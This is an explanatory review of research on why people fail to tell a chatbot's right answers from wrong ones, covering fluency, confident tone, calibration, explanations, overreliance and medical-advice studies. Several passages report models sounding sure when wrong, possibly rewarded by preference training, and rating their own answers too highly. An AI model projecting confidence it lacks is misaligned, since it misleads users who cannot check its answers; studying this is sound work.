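A user who knows that 87% of a chatbot's definite answers are right still has to decide whether a particular answer is wrong. If she can't check it, she can judge it only by its text. Readers tend to believe a text more when it is easy to read and when its author sounds sure. These habits work fairly well with human sources, but they are a poor guide to which of a chatbot's answers are wrong.

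### Why fluent text seems true

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. It can affect belief even when it has nothing to do with the content. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz in which people read statements once and judged whether they were true. Some statements were in black ink on a white background and others in yellow ink, which was hard to read. Participants judged the yellow statements true at about the rate expected by chance and the black ones true more often, whether or not the statements were actually true.

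Repeating a statement also makes people more likely to believe it. The most common explanation, summarised in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people have learned that easily processed statements tend to be true. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people rely on this ease of processing, or fluency, to the extent that it has predicted truth in their experience. If he is right, people who kept finding that fluent statements were false would learn to distrust them.

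True statements seem to feel easier to take in, but perhaps only to people who already know they are true. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments, with 712 participants in total, that compared how easily people read or heard true and false information. Participants found statements easier to read when they knew them to be true, but in one experiment true statements were no easier to read when participants didn't know whether they were true. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer, so she may learn very little about whether a reply is true from how easy it is to read.

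Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, asked whether people are justified in using fluency as a cue, and approached the question through Bayes' theorem. Applied to well-written text, the theorem says

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{fluent})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{fluent})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{false})}$$

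The last fraction works like the one Goldman used for agreement among experts. Suppose 80% of the accurate articles on some subject are well written, but only 40% of the inaccurate ones. The fraction is then 2, so good writing doubles the odds that an article is accurate. A chatbot writes well nearly all the time. If 99% of both its true and its false answers are fluent, the fraction is 1, and the prose doesn't help the reader tell which answers are true.

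Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished writing is a sign of competence only while it is hard to fake, and that language models have made faking it very easy. To see whether readers have adjusted, the researchers showed short texts on silk, matcha and quantum computing to 81 people with no expertise in those subjects. Some texts were true, and others contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Without labels or other aids, readers rated the fabricated texts 6.28 out of 10 for truth on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant reported going by how the text "was worded and flowed".

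This experiment has two weaknesses. First, the researchers matched the fabrications to the true texts in length and tone, so readers could not use either to tell them apart. Real chatbot errors may sometimes be easier to spot. Second, the true text in this condition was always about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk or matcha, so readers may have found the true text harder to believe because of its topic.

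### Why a confident speaker is usually worth believing

People also treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit called the confidence heuristic. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred one, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably sound more confident than Ben, and he does well to defer to her even if she never mentions her sister.

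Judging a claim by how confident the speaker sounds works only when speakers' confidence roughly matches their knowledge and speaker and hearer want the same outcome. A used-car dealer may know far more about a car than the customer does, but his confidence that it will run for another five years is weak evidence because he wants to sell it.

To test the heuristic, Pulford and colleagues asked 56 students to work in pairs and identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that the partner couldn't see. On most trials, one partner had a good likeness and the other had a poor one that didn't strongly resemble any of the nine. In a pilot without discussion, people with a good likeness chose the right face 73% of the time and averaged 71% confidence in those correct choices. People with a poor likeness chose the right face 7% of the time and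 averaged 38% confidence in their wrong choices. Confidence was therefore a good guide to who had the better evidence. When the pairs talked, the partner with better evidence tended to be more confident and more persuasive, as the heuristic predicts.

In a later experiment with geometric shapes, Pulford and colleagues found a similar effect whether partners met face to face or exchanged instant messages. They had expected a weaker effect in messages, which lack tone of voice and facial expression. The result suggests that people convey confidence mostly through their words, which a chatbot can also do. Partners with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, as a chatbot nearly always does when asked a question, and going first may itself have been persuasive.

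A chatbot's confident tone is often a poor guide to whether it knows the answer, because preference training can reward an assured tone even in wrong answers. People can correct for misplaced confidence in a human speaker. Pulford and colleagues cite earlier research in which listeners gave confident speakers the benefit of the doubt, but trusted them less once feedback showed that the confidence was misplaced. Chatbot users often get no such feedback on medical and legal answers.

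### How much information users miss

A model's probabilities contain some information about which of its answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches users. They showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

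The researchers used three older models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on ten academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini, a small version of GPT-4o, gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers measured the model's confidence in each answer as a probability, which participants did not see. For multiple choice, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

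One measure of how well confidence matches accuracy is expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences according to how many answers each bin contains:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the total number of answers and |B_m| is the number in bin m. Suppose a user rates each of ten answers 90% likely to be right, and five of them are right. All ten fall into the same bin, so the error is 10/10 × |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.4. If she had rated each answer at 50%, the error would have been zero, even though her ratings would not have distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones.

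Discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones, therefore needs its own measure. Steyvers and colleagues used the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} I(C_i > C_j)$$

C_i is the confidence in right answer i, C_j is the confidence in wrong answer j, and I is 1 if C_i is higher and 0 otherwise, though ties usually count as a half. If a user rates two right answers at 90% and 60% and two wrong answers at 70% and 50%, the right answer is rated higher in three of the four pairs, so her AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and rating every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

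The table compares the models' confidence with that of users who read ordinary explanations and of users who read explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| | ECE: model | ECE: users | ECE: users, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: users | AUC: users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
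| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models, and this discrimination gap was similar for all three models. The calibration gap varied much more. Users were far worse calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mostly because they overestimated how often those models were right, but only a little worse than GPT-4o mini.

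The choice of questions could explain some of the overestimation, but not users' overestimation of PaLM 2. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the final sets right. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia correctly, so a participant who expected its usual performance would have looked overconfident here. PaLM 2, however, scored about the same on the full set of multiple-choice questions (51%) as on the selected ones (50%), and its users had the largest calibration error.

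### Length and expressions of doubt

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. The answer could come with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

Users responded strongly to the expressions of doubt and were less confident in answers that sounded less sure. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations. The data were 25 times more likely if going from short to long explanations raised confidence than if it made no difference, and the evidence that short explanations raised confidence compared with none was even stronger. Yet the extra text didn't help users pick out the right answers. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations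 and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times more likely if there was no real difference than if there was one.

The doubtful explanations sometimes differed in substance as well as tone. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity when asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. When the researchers told it to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. In the short version of the explanation, it switched to a wrong answer. Users may therefore have been reacting to bad arguments as well as to "I am not sure". A further experiment with 81 people reduced this problem by having the models rewrite their ordinary explanations in a more or less confident tone. Users again separated right from wrong answers better when the tone matched the model's confidence,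 with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot that adjusted its wording to its confidence, but no participant used one. They took the existing ratings and kept only those where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept the "not sure" version when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and the "sure" version when it was above 75%. They chose these cut-offs to give good results on the same data, which probably inflates the figures somewhat. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of the 0.69 from the chosen cut-offs, which is still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

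Matching the model's wording to its confidence helped participants judge its answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Participants who learned that an answer was doubtful still had to know a better one to do better. Outside the laboratory, they could look it up or ask a professional, so these experiments probably understate how useful an honest "I am not sure" can be.

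Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why ordinary explanations sound more certain than the models' probabilities warrant. One is that preference training may encourage long, detailed explanations, if the people comparing answers like them. The other is that, once an answer is part of the text, the model may continue with whatever best supports it, much as people talk up a choice they have already made. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gives some support to the second reason. It found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. Some wrong answers got a confidence close to zero when they appeared as the user's but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's.

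### Explanations and false trust

An explanation could also help users by letting them follow the reasoning and notice a mistake. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high-school graduates, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most could not have solved the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

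The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument written afterwards in favour of the answer, or arguments on both sides.

| | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Judgments correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
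| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument in favour | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The effects in the table are milder. Full reasoning made people accept more right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they made as many correct judgments as the group with two-sided arguments. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about four percentage points, and two-sided arguments lowered it by seven. Each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so even a seven-point change is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance.

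The researchers also report "false trust", the share of wrong answers among those a user judged correct. It was highest (47.3%) for people who saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) for those who saw both sides, which gives little reason to prefer an answer without an explanation.

Still, the best groups judged only 60% of the answers correctly, and guessing would have given 50% because half the answers were wrong. For yes-or-no judgments like these, 60% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60, almost exactly what Steyvers and colleagues found with different models and questions.

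Participants' sense of whether an explanation had helped was also misleading. When they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgments were correct. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. They may have been right to distrust reasoning they couldn't follow, since most of the answers that came with it were wrong.

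In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked at longer answers to more ordinary questions. Three evaluators rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. They tended to give higher ratings to answers that were longer or had more references, even when the references were irrelevant. Asked about a trip to Japan that could only take place in mid-May, Le Chat recommended cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by then. Evaluators rarely reported such misplaced information. They also didn't object when Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter in the question did not exist, then listed changes as if they were related to it.

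The researchers conclude that people noticed fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible. Their examples fit this conclusion, but they didn't measure how many errors evaluators caught at different levels of fluency. The questions and rating forms also changed between rounds. The evaluators all belonged to the research team and may have grown tired. The study offers examples of what careful readers can overlook, but the controlled experiments give better evidence about the effect of wording.

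### Who can see the errors

Users who think they know a subject well are not necessarily better at telling a chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones, though actually knowing more may help. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each topic. Among users of GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half the questions right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, and the researchers found no evidence of a difference.

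Knowing the answer to the specific question seems to help much more. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time when they said they already knew the solution, but only 47% of the time, no better than guessing, when they said they couldn't solve the problem. The 80% figure is based on few judgments because participants seldom knew the solution, but the direction of the difference is what one would expect.

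In *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten specialists, in fields from toxicology to ballroom dance, to write ten questions each about their own subject and rate the answers from ChatGPT and YouChat, a search chatbot. The 200 answers averaged 4.5 out of 5 for coherence. For accuracy, 111 answers fell into the top two categories and 38 into the bottom two. The toxicologist noticed that ChatGPT had listed the causes of the wrong type of acidosis, and the dance expert noticed that YouChat had described an ordinary waltz instead of a Viennese one. A user who didn't already know the difference could easily miss either mistake.

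Peskoff and Stewart had no lay readers for comparison, so they could not measure how much expertise helped. The experts did not catch everything, either. A neuroscientist gave full marks for accuracy to an answer citing a journal article that neither she nor the researchers could find. She may have been right about the science but not checked the reference. The experts also rated coherent and concise answers as more accurate on average, so style may have been some guide to accuracy. But the same person gave all the ratings for an answer, and good writing may have made an answer seem more accurate even to an expert. By contrast, in a larger audit of four AI search engines, which Peskoff and Stewart cite, the answers that readers found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations.

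The 2023 error rates don't measure how accurate current chatbots are, but readers still have difficulty spotting errors. For example, only someone who knows two similar conditions can see that an answer has mixed them up, because the mistaken answer reads as well as the correct one.

### What should carry over to stronger models

People's responses to length, fluency and a confident tone are unlikely to depend much on which model wrote the text. People may rely less on these cues if they learn from experience that fluent answers can be wrong, as Unkelbach's account predicts. However, they have fewer chances to learn this from a more accurate chatbot.

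The tendency to overestimate chatbots should shrink as they improve, and could even reverse. A user who is 90% confident in every answer would have a calibration error of 0.35 with GPT-3.5, which was right 55% of the time on the questions Steyvers and colleagues chose, and 0.03 with a model that is right 87% of the time. She would be almost perfectly calibrated with the stronger model, but her AUC would be 0.5 with both because she still could not tell which answers were wrong. Discrimination is therefore more important to measure than calibration for stronger models.

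Wording that reflects a model's confidence can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model is more confident when it is right, and the evidence on newer models is mixed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that answers given with higher stated confidence are usually more accurate. But on a difficult test that combines text and images, all eight models were overconfident. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from about 10 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 5, to almost 60. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found little difference between models' confidence in right and wrong answers.

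*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Calibration was generally better in larger models and with more reasoning, but not always in newer models. Two models beat the human tester on a score that penalises misplaced confidence, so good calibration is possible.

Models may be least likely to warn users about the questions where users most need a warning. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated an average confidence of 88% but got 79% of answers right. As questions became harder, their confidence fell less than their accuracy, so they were most overconfident on the hardest questions, as people are.

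The results on wording may not carry over directly to the long answers people often get from chatbots today. Steyvers and colleagues tested questions with a single short answer, where "I am not sure" can apply to only one thing. A page of advice on a tenancy dispute may contain twenty claims, two of them wrong. Putting "I am not sure" at the top would make the reader less confident in all twenty, so to be useful it would have to be attached to the two doubtful ones.

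## How often users accept wrong answers

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with advice. A user may think an answer is probably right and still not act on it, or doubt it and act on it anyway because she has nothing better. Overreliance means accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject. It uses Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance, which requires that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

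### Measuring reliance

Researchers measure overreliance as the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that they reject. They need both measures because the overall rate of agreement doesn't show whether people accepted the right answers. Someone who accepts 90 of 100 answers has judged every answer correctly if the ten she rejected were the only wrong ones, but has made at least ten mistakes if those ten were right.

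These shares still don't show what difference the chatbot made, because a person who accepts a wrong answer may have been about to give the same answer herself. To find out, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants answer alone, then showed them the AI's answer and let them change their minds. The informative cases are those in which either the participant or the AI starts out right, but not both:

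| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for two ratios built from these cases, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

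$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{incorrect AI reliance}}$$

Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right. On 40 of those 80, the user's first answer was wrong, and she switches to the chatbot's answer on 30 of them, so her RAIR is 30/40 = 0.75. Of the 20 questions the chatbot got wrong, she first answered ten correctly and keeps her answer on four, so her RSR is 4/10 = 0.4. On the other ten, she had the same wrong answer as the chatbot and keeps it. She has accepted 16 of the chatbot's 20 errors, an overreliance rate of 80%, but only six of those errors replaced a right answer, while switching corrected 30 of her wrong answers.

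For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between a person's first guess and the AI's figure that the person moves. If a user guesses that two towns are 40 miles apart, the chatbot answers 60 and she settles on 55, she has moved 15 of the 20 miles, a weight of 0.75. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers don't measure reliance, only whether people with the AI do better than people without it. People with the AI can do better even while accepting every error it makes, if it makes few enough.

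### Cognitive surrender

The most direct evidence on chatbots comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, rather than using it to aid one's own reasoning, as one would a calculator. They ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses before collecting the data. Including a small online sample, the research covered 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, each of which was one person's attempt at one question.

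The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10.

Participants answered seven such questions, each with a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside it that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on a random half or so of the questions and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short, confident explanation. Because the experimenters set the chatbot's accuracy, it does not measure how accurate GPT-4o is on its own.

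In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers in all three experiments. For the second experiment, the columns with a chatbot cover only people who consulted it at least twice.

| Right answers (%) | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
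|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, correct chatbot answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 14. Because the chatbot was right about half the time, people who had it were slightly more accurate on average than people who didn't, at about 51% against 46%. Their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. They put their overall confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without a chatbot, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after each question. It averaged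 82.2% when a chatbot was available and 77.5% when it wasn't, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues had found a similar gap in people's confidence in a model's answers, while Shaw and Nave found it in people's confidence in their own answers.

### What the 80% and the 73% are shares of

Across all the experiments, including the groups with time limits or bonuses, participants accepted the chatbot's answer on 73.2% of the trials on which they consulted it and it was wrong. They rejected the wrong answer and found the right one on 19.7% of these trials, and rejected it but still got the question wrong on 7.1%. In the first experiment alone, they accepted the wrong answer on 79.8% of such trials, so accounts of this research give both 73% and about 80%.

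In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the questions it was set to get wrong. When they did, they adopted its error 79.8% of the time, which comes to about 42% of those questions (0.528 × 0.798). On most of the others, they never saw the error. The two earlier figures therefore don't mean that three quarters of people believe whatever a chatbot tells them, or that people accepted three quarters of all the wrong answers on offer.

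Many people who accepted an error would have made the same error alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one. In the first experiment, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all questions. If it affected only the questions on which people opened it, it lowered accuracy on those questions by about 27 points (14.3/0.528). Out of every 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot, users accepted its answer in about 80, but by this rough estimate, only about 27 turned a right answer into a wrong one. The same calculation for a right chatbot gives a gain of about 46 points per consultation.

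The figures also don't measure how much participants thought. Shaw and Nave count every accepted error as surrender, but someone could have worked on the bat-and-ball problem for two minutes, arrived at 10 cents and taken the chatbot's answer as confirmation. Participants still accepted right answers (92.7% in the first experiment) more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

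Shaw and Nave's participants might well have accepted fewer errors if the errors had looked odd or if someone had asked them to look for them. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants' only task was to judge whether answers were right, and they accepted about half of the wrong ones. The difference between this rate and the 80% in Shaw and Nave's experiment could come from the task, the questions, or the fact that Shaw and Nave counted only people who had chosen to ask the chatbot. An acceptance rate from one experiment is therefore a poor estimate of what people do elsewhere.

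### Time limits, bonuses and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 of 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. These participants consulted the chatbot slightly less often than the others (on 49.9% of trials, against 53.9%), although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on it more. Participants under time pressure accepted wrong answers about as often as the others (72.3%, against 74.6%), but when they rejected one, they were much worse at finding the right answer. In the pooled data, people under time pressure who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer and found the right one on only 6.2% of trials.

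When the chatbot was right, its help more than made up for the 30-second time limit. People who used it at least twice answered 71.3% of questions correctly, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time and no chatbot. However, these frequent users chose how often to use it, and they trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less than people who rarely opened it. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more accepted more of its errors, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking accepted fewer.

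In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they weren't just more suspicious of everything it said. Because the bonus and the feedback always came together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. If the feedback was the main cause, the result will help little with the medical and legal questions on which users never find out who was right.

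Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce surrender without eliminating it, but the comparison with people working alone is less encouraging. A bonus and feedback raised accuracy without a chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%, so participants who received them had more correct answers to lose. Wrong chatbot answers lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for participants with no bonus. Each participant answered only one question without the chatbot, so this difference may be due to chance, but the harm from wrong answers did not clearly shrink. When the chatbot was wrong half the time, participants with the bonus and feedback averaged 63.3%, no better than without the chatbot.

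### When the right answer does not get through

In these experiments, the chatbot received the researchers' exact question. People who ask about their own lives have to describe the problem themselves, and a good description may need knowledge that they lack. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. With a group of doctors, they wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine being in one of them at home, name the condition causing the symptoms and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating themselves. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked, mostly web search.

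| Right (%) | Condition | Course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using the same models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. The researchers also tried two of the usual tests, multiple-choice medical questions and conversations with simulated patients, but neither predicted where real users would fail.

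These models gave the right answer when they had the facts, so the fall from 94.9% to 34.5% should not be read as overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer. The university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), lists three problems: users often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and answers mixed good and bad information that users could not tell apart.

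According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, about half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users left out. One participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. She had left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain given in the scenario, which would probably have pointed to gallstones. If she believed it was indigestion, a researcher would score that as overreliance. But teaching her to doubt chatbots would at best have left her without a diagnosis, when she needed someone to ask where the pain was.

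Two other participants had the same scenario, with a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache terrible, and GPT-4o suggested that it was a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark room. The other wrote that it was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told him to go to an emergency room. Sudden onset is an important sign of bleeding on the brain, so the model was right to respond to it, but a patient who doesn't know this has no reason to mention it.

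When an answer mixes good and bad advice, a user can also reject the good advice. If a chatbot tells a user with gallstones that she may have gallstones or indigestion, and she settles on indigestion, she has rejected the right answer as well as accepted a wrong one. A rate of overreliance alone would not count the rejection.

Poor communication between users and models explains much less of the failure to choose the right course of action. The models alone chose wrongly in 43.7% of cases, and people using them did only about 12 points worse. Even a user who described her symptoms perfectly and followed the advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place. As a possible explanation, Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI, suggested to The New York Times that models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and have little exposure to the looser decision-making that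 doctors learn through experience.

The scenarios were invented, which could bias the results either way. Real patients can feel where it hurts and have more at stake than participants in an online study, which might make their answers more accurate. But they may also be frightened, and no doctor has written out the relevant facts for them.

### Newer models

GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, is now obsolete. OpenAI said in a reply reported by The Star that its current models answer health questions much better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more questions should help with the problem that Bean and colleagues found. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) notes that doctors have always dealt with incomplete accounts by taking a history, and cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis made after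 the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis. Breda and Sunshine (2026) start from the same observation in *SymptomAI*, which covers their work at Google on a chatbot for assessing everyday symptoms.

One of the Bean study's researchers responds to the objection about old models in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, arguing that tests of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Evidence supports this for the choice of where to seek care, at least up to early 2026. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 case descriptions to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best, o1-mini, got 74% right. Newer models were not better overall, although reasoning models had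 become better at recognising when people could look after themselves.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on 960 of its responses to 60 cases written by clinicians. The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of all emergencies. Some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, for example, would have waited a day or two to see someone. When a case description added that family or friends had played down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

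These tests gave the models complete written cases and involved no patients, so they can show that a model's own advice is still poor but not whether ordinary people now get more out of it. No one yet seems to have directly repeated the experiment by Bean and colleagues with human participants and the models of late 2026. Models given all the facts already named conditions correctly in 94.9% of cases, which leaves newer models almost no room to improve on that task. Any gain in naming conditions would have to come from better questions and clearer answers.

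### Health advice that people do not follow

Outside experiments, people can read a chatbot's advice without acting on it. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Yun and Bickmore asked 297 people in May 2024 which online sources they had used for health information in the past year, whether they had followed the advice, and whether they had checked it elsewhere.

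| Source | Users | Followed the advice (%) | Cross-checked it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health websites | 203 | 65.0 | 31.0 |
| Search engines | 291 | 63.2 | 49.5 |
| Health apps | 54 | 58.5 | 11.3 |
| Health forums | 84 | 58.3 | 22.6 |
| Social media | 119 | 50.0 | 36.4 |
| Chatbots | 63 | 48.4 | 19.4 |
| Voice assistants | 24 | 41.7 | 12.5 |

Chatbot users followed the advice less often than users of any other source except voice assistants such as Siri, but the median trustworthiness rating was 4 out of 5 for every source. This illustrates why researchers measure reliance separately from trust.

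Yun and Bickmore attribute the low rate to caution, but cautious users would presumably have checked more, and chatbot users checked less than half as often as search engine users (last column). Perhaps people didn't check advice they never intended to follow. Questions put to chatbots were also more often about diet and fitness, and less often about medication, than those taken to health websites, and people often ignore exercise advice even when it is sound. With only 63 chatbot users, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 61%, so the survey can't reliably show whether chatbots differ from social media or forums.

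The survey also did not record whether the advice was correct. If most of it was right, the people who ignored it relied on it too little. The survey does suggest that people did not automatically act on chatbots' health advice, at least in 2024, when far fewer people were asking for it.

### When checking pays

Users who reject some of a chatbot's answers to avoid its errors will sometimes reject correct ones. If the chatbot is right much more often than a user would be on her own, she might do best to accept all its answers. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a statistically superior system may be "adaptive or even optimal".

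Let a be the share of questions that the chatbot answers correctly. Suppose that a user who checks its answers replaces a share s of its errors with the right answer, and wrongly rejects a share f of its right answers. Checking changes her accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,s - a\,f$$

and this is positive only if

$$s > \frac{a}{1-a}\, f$$

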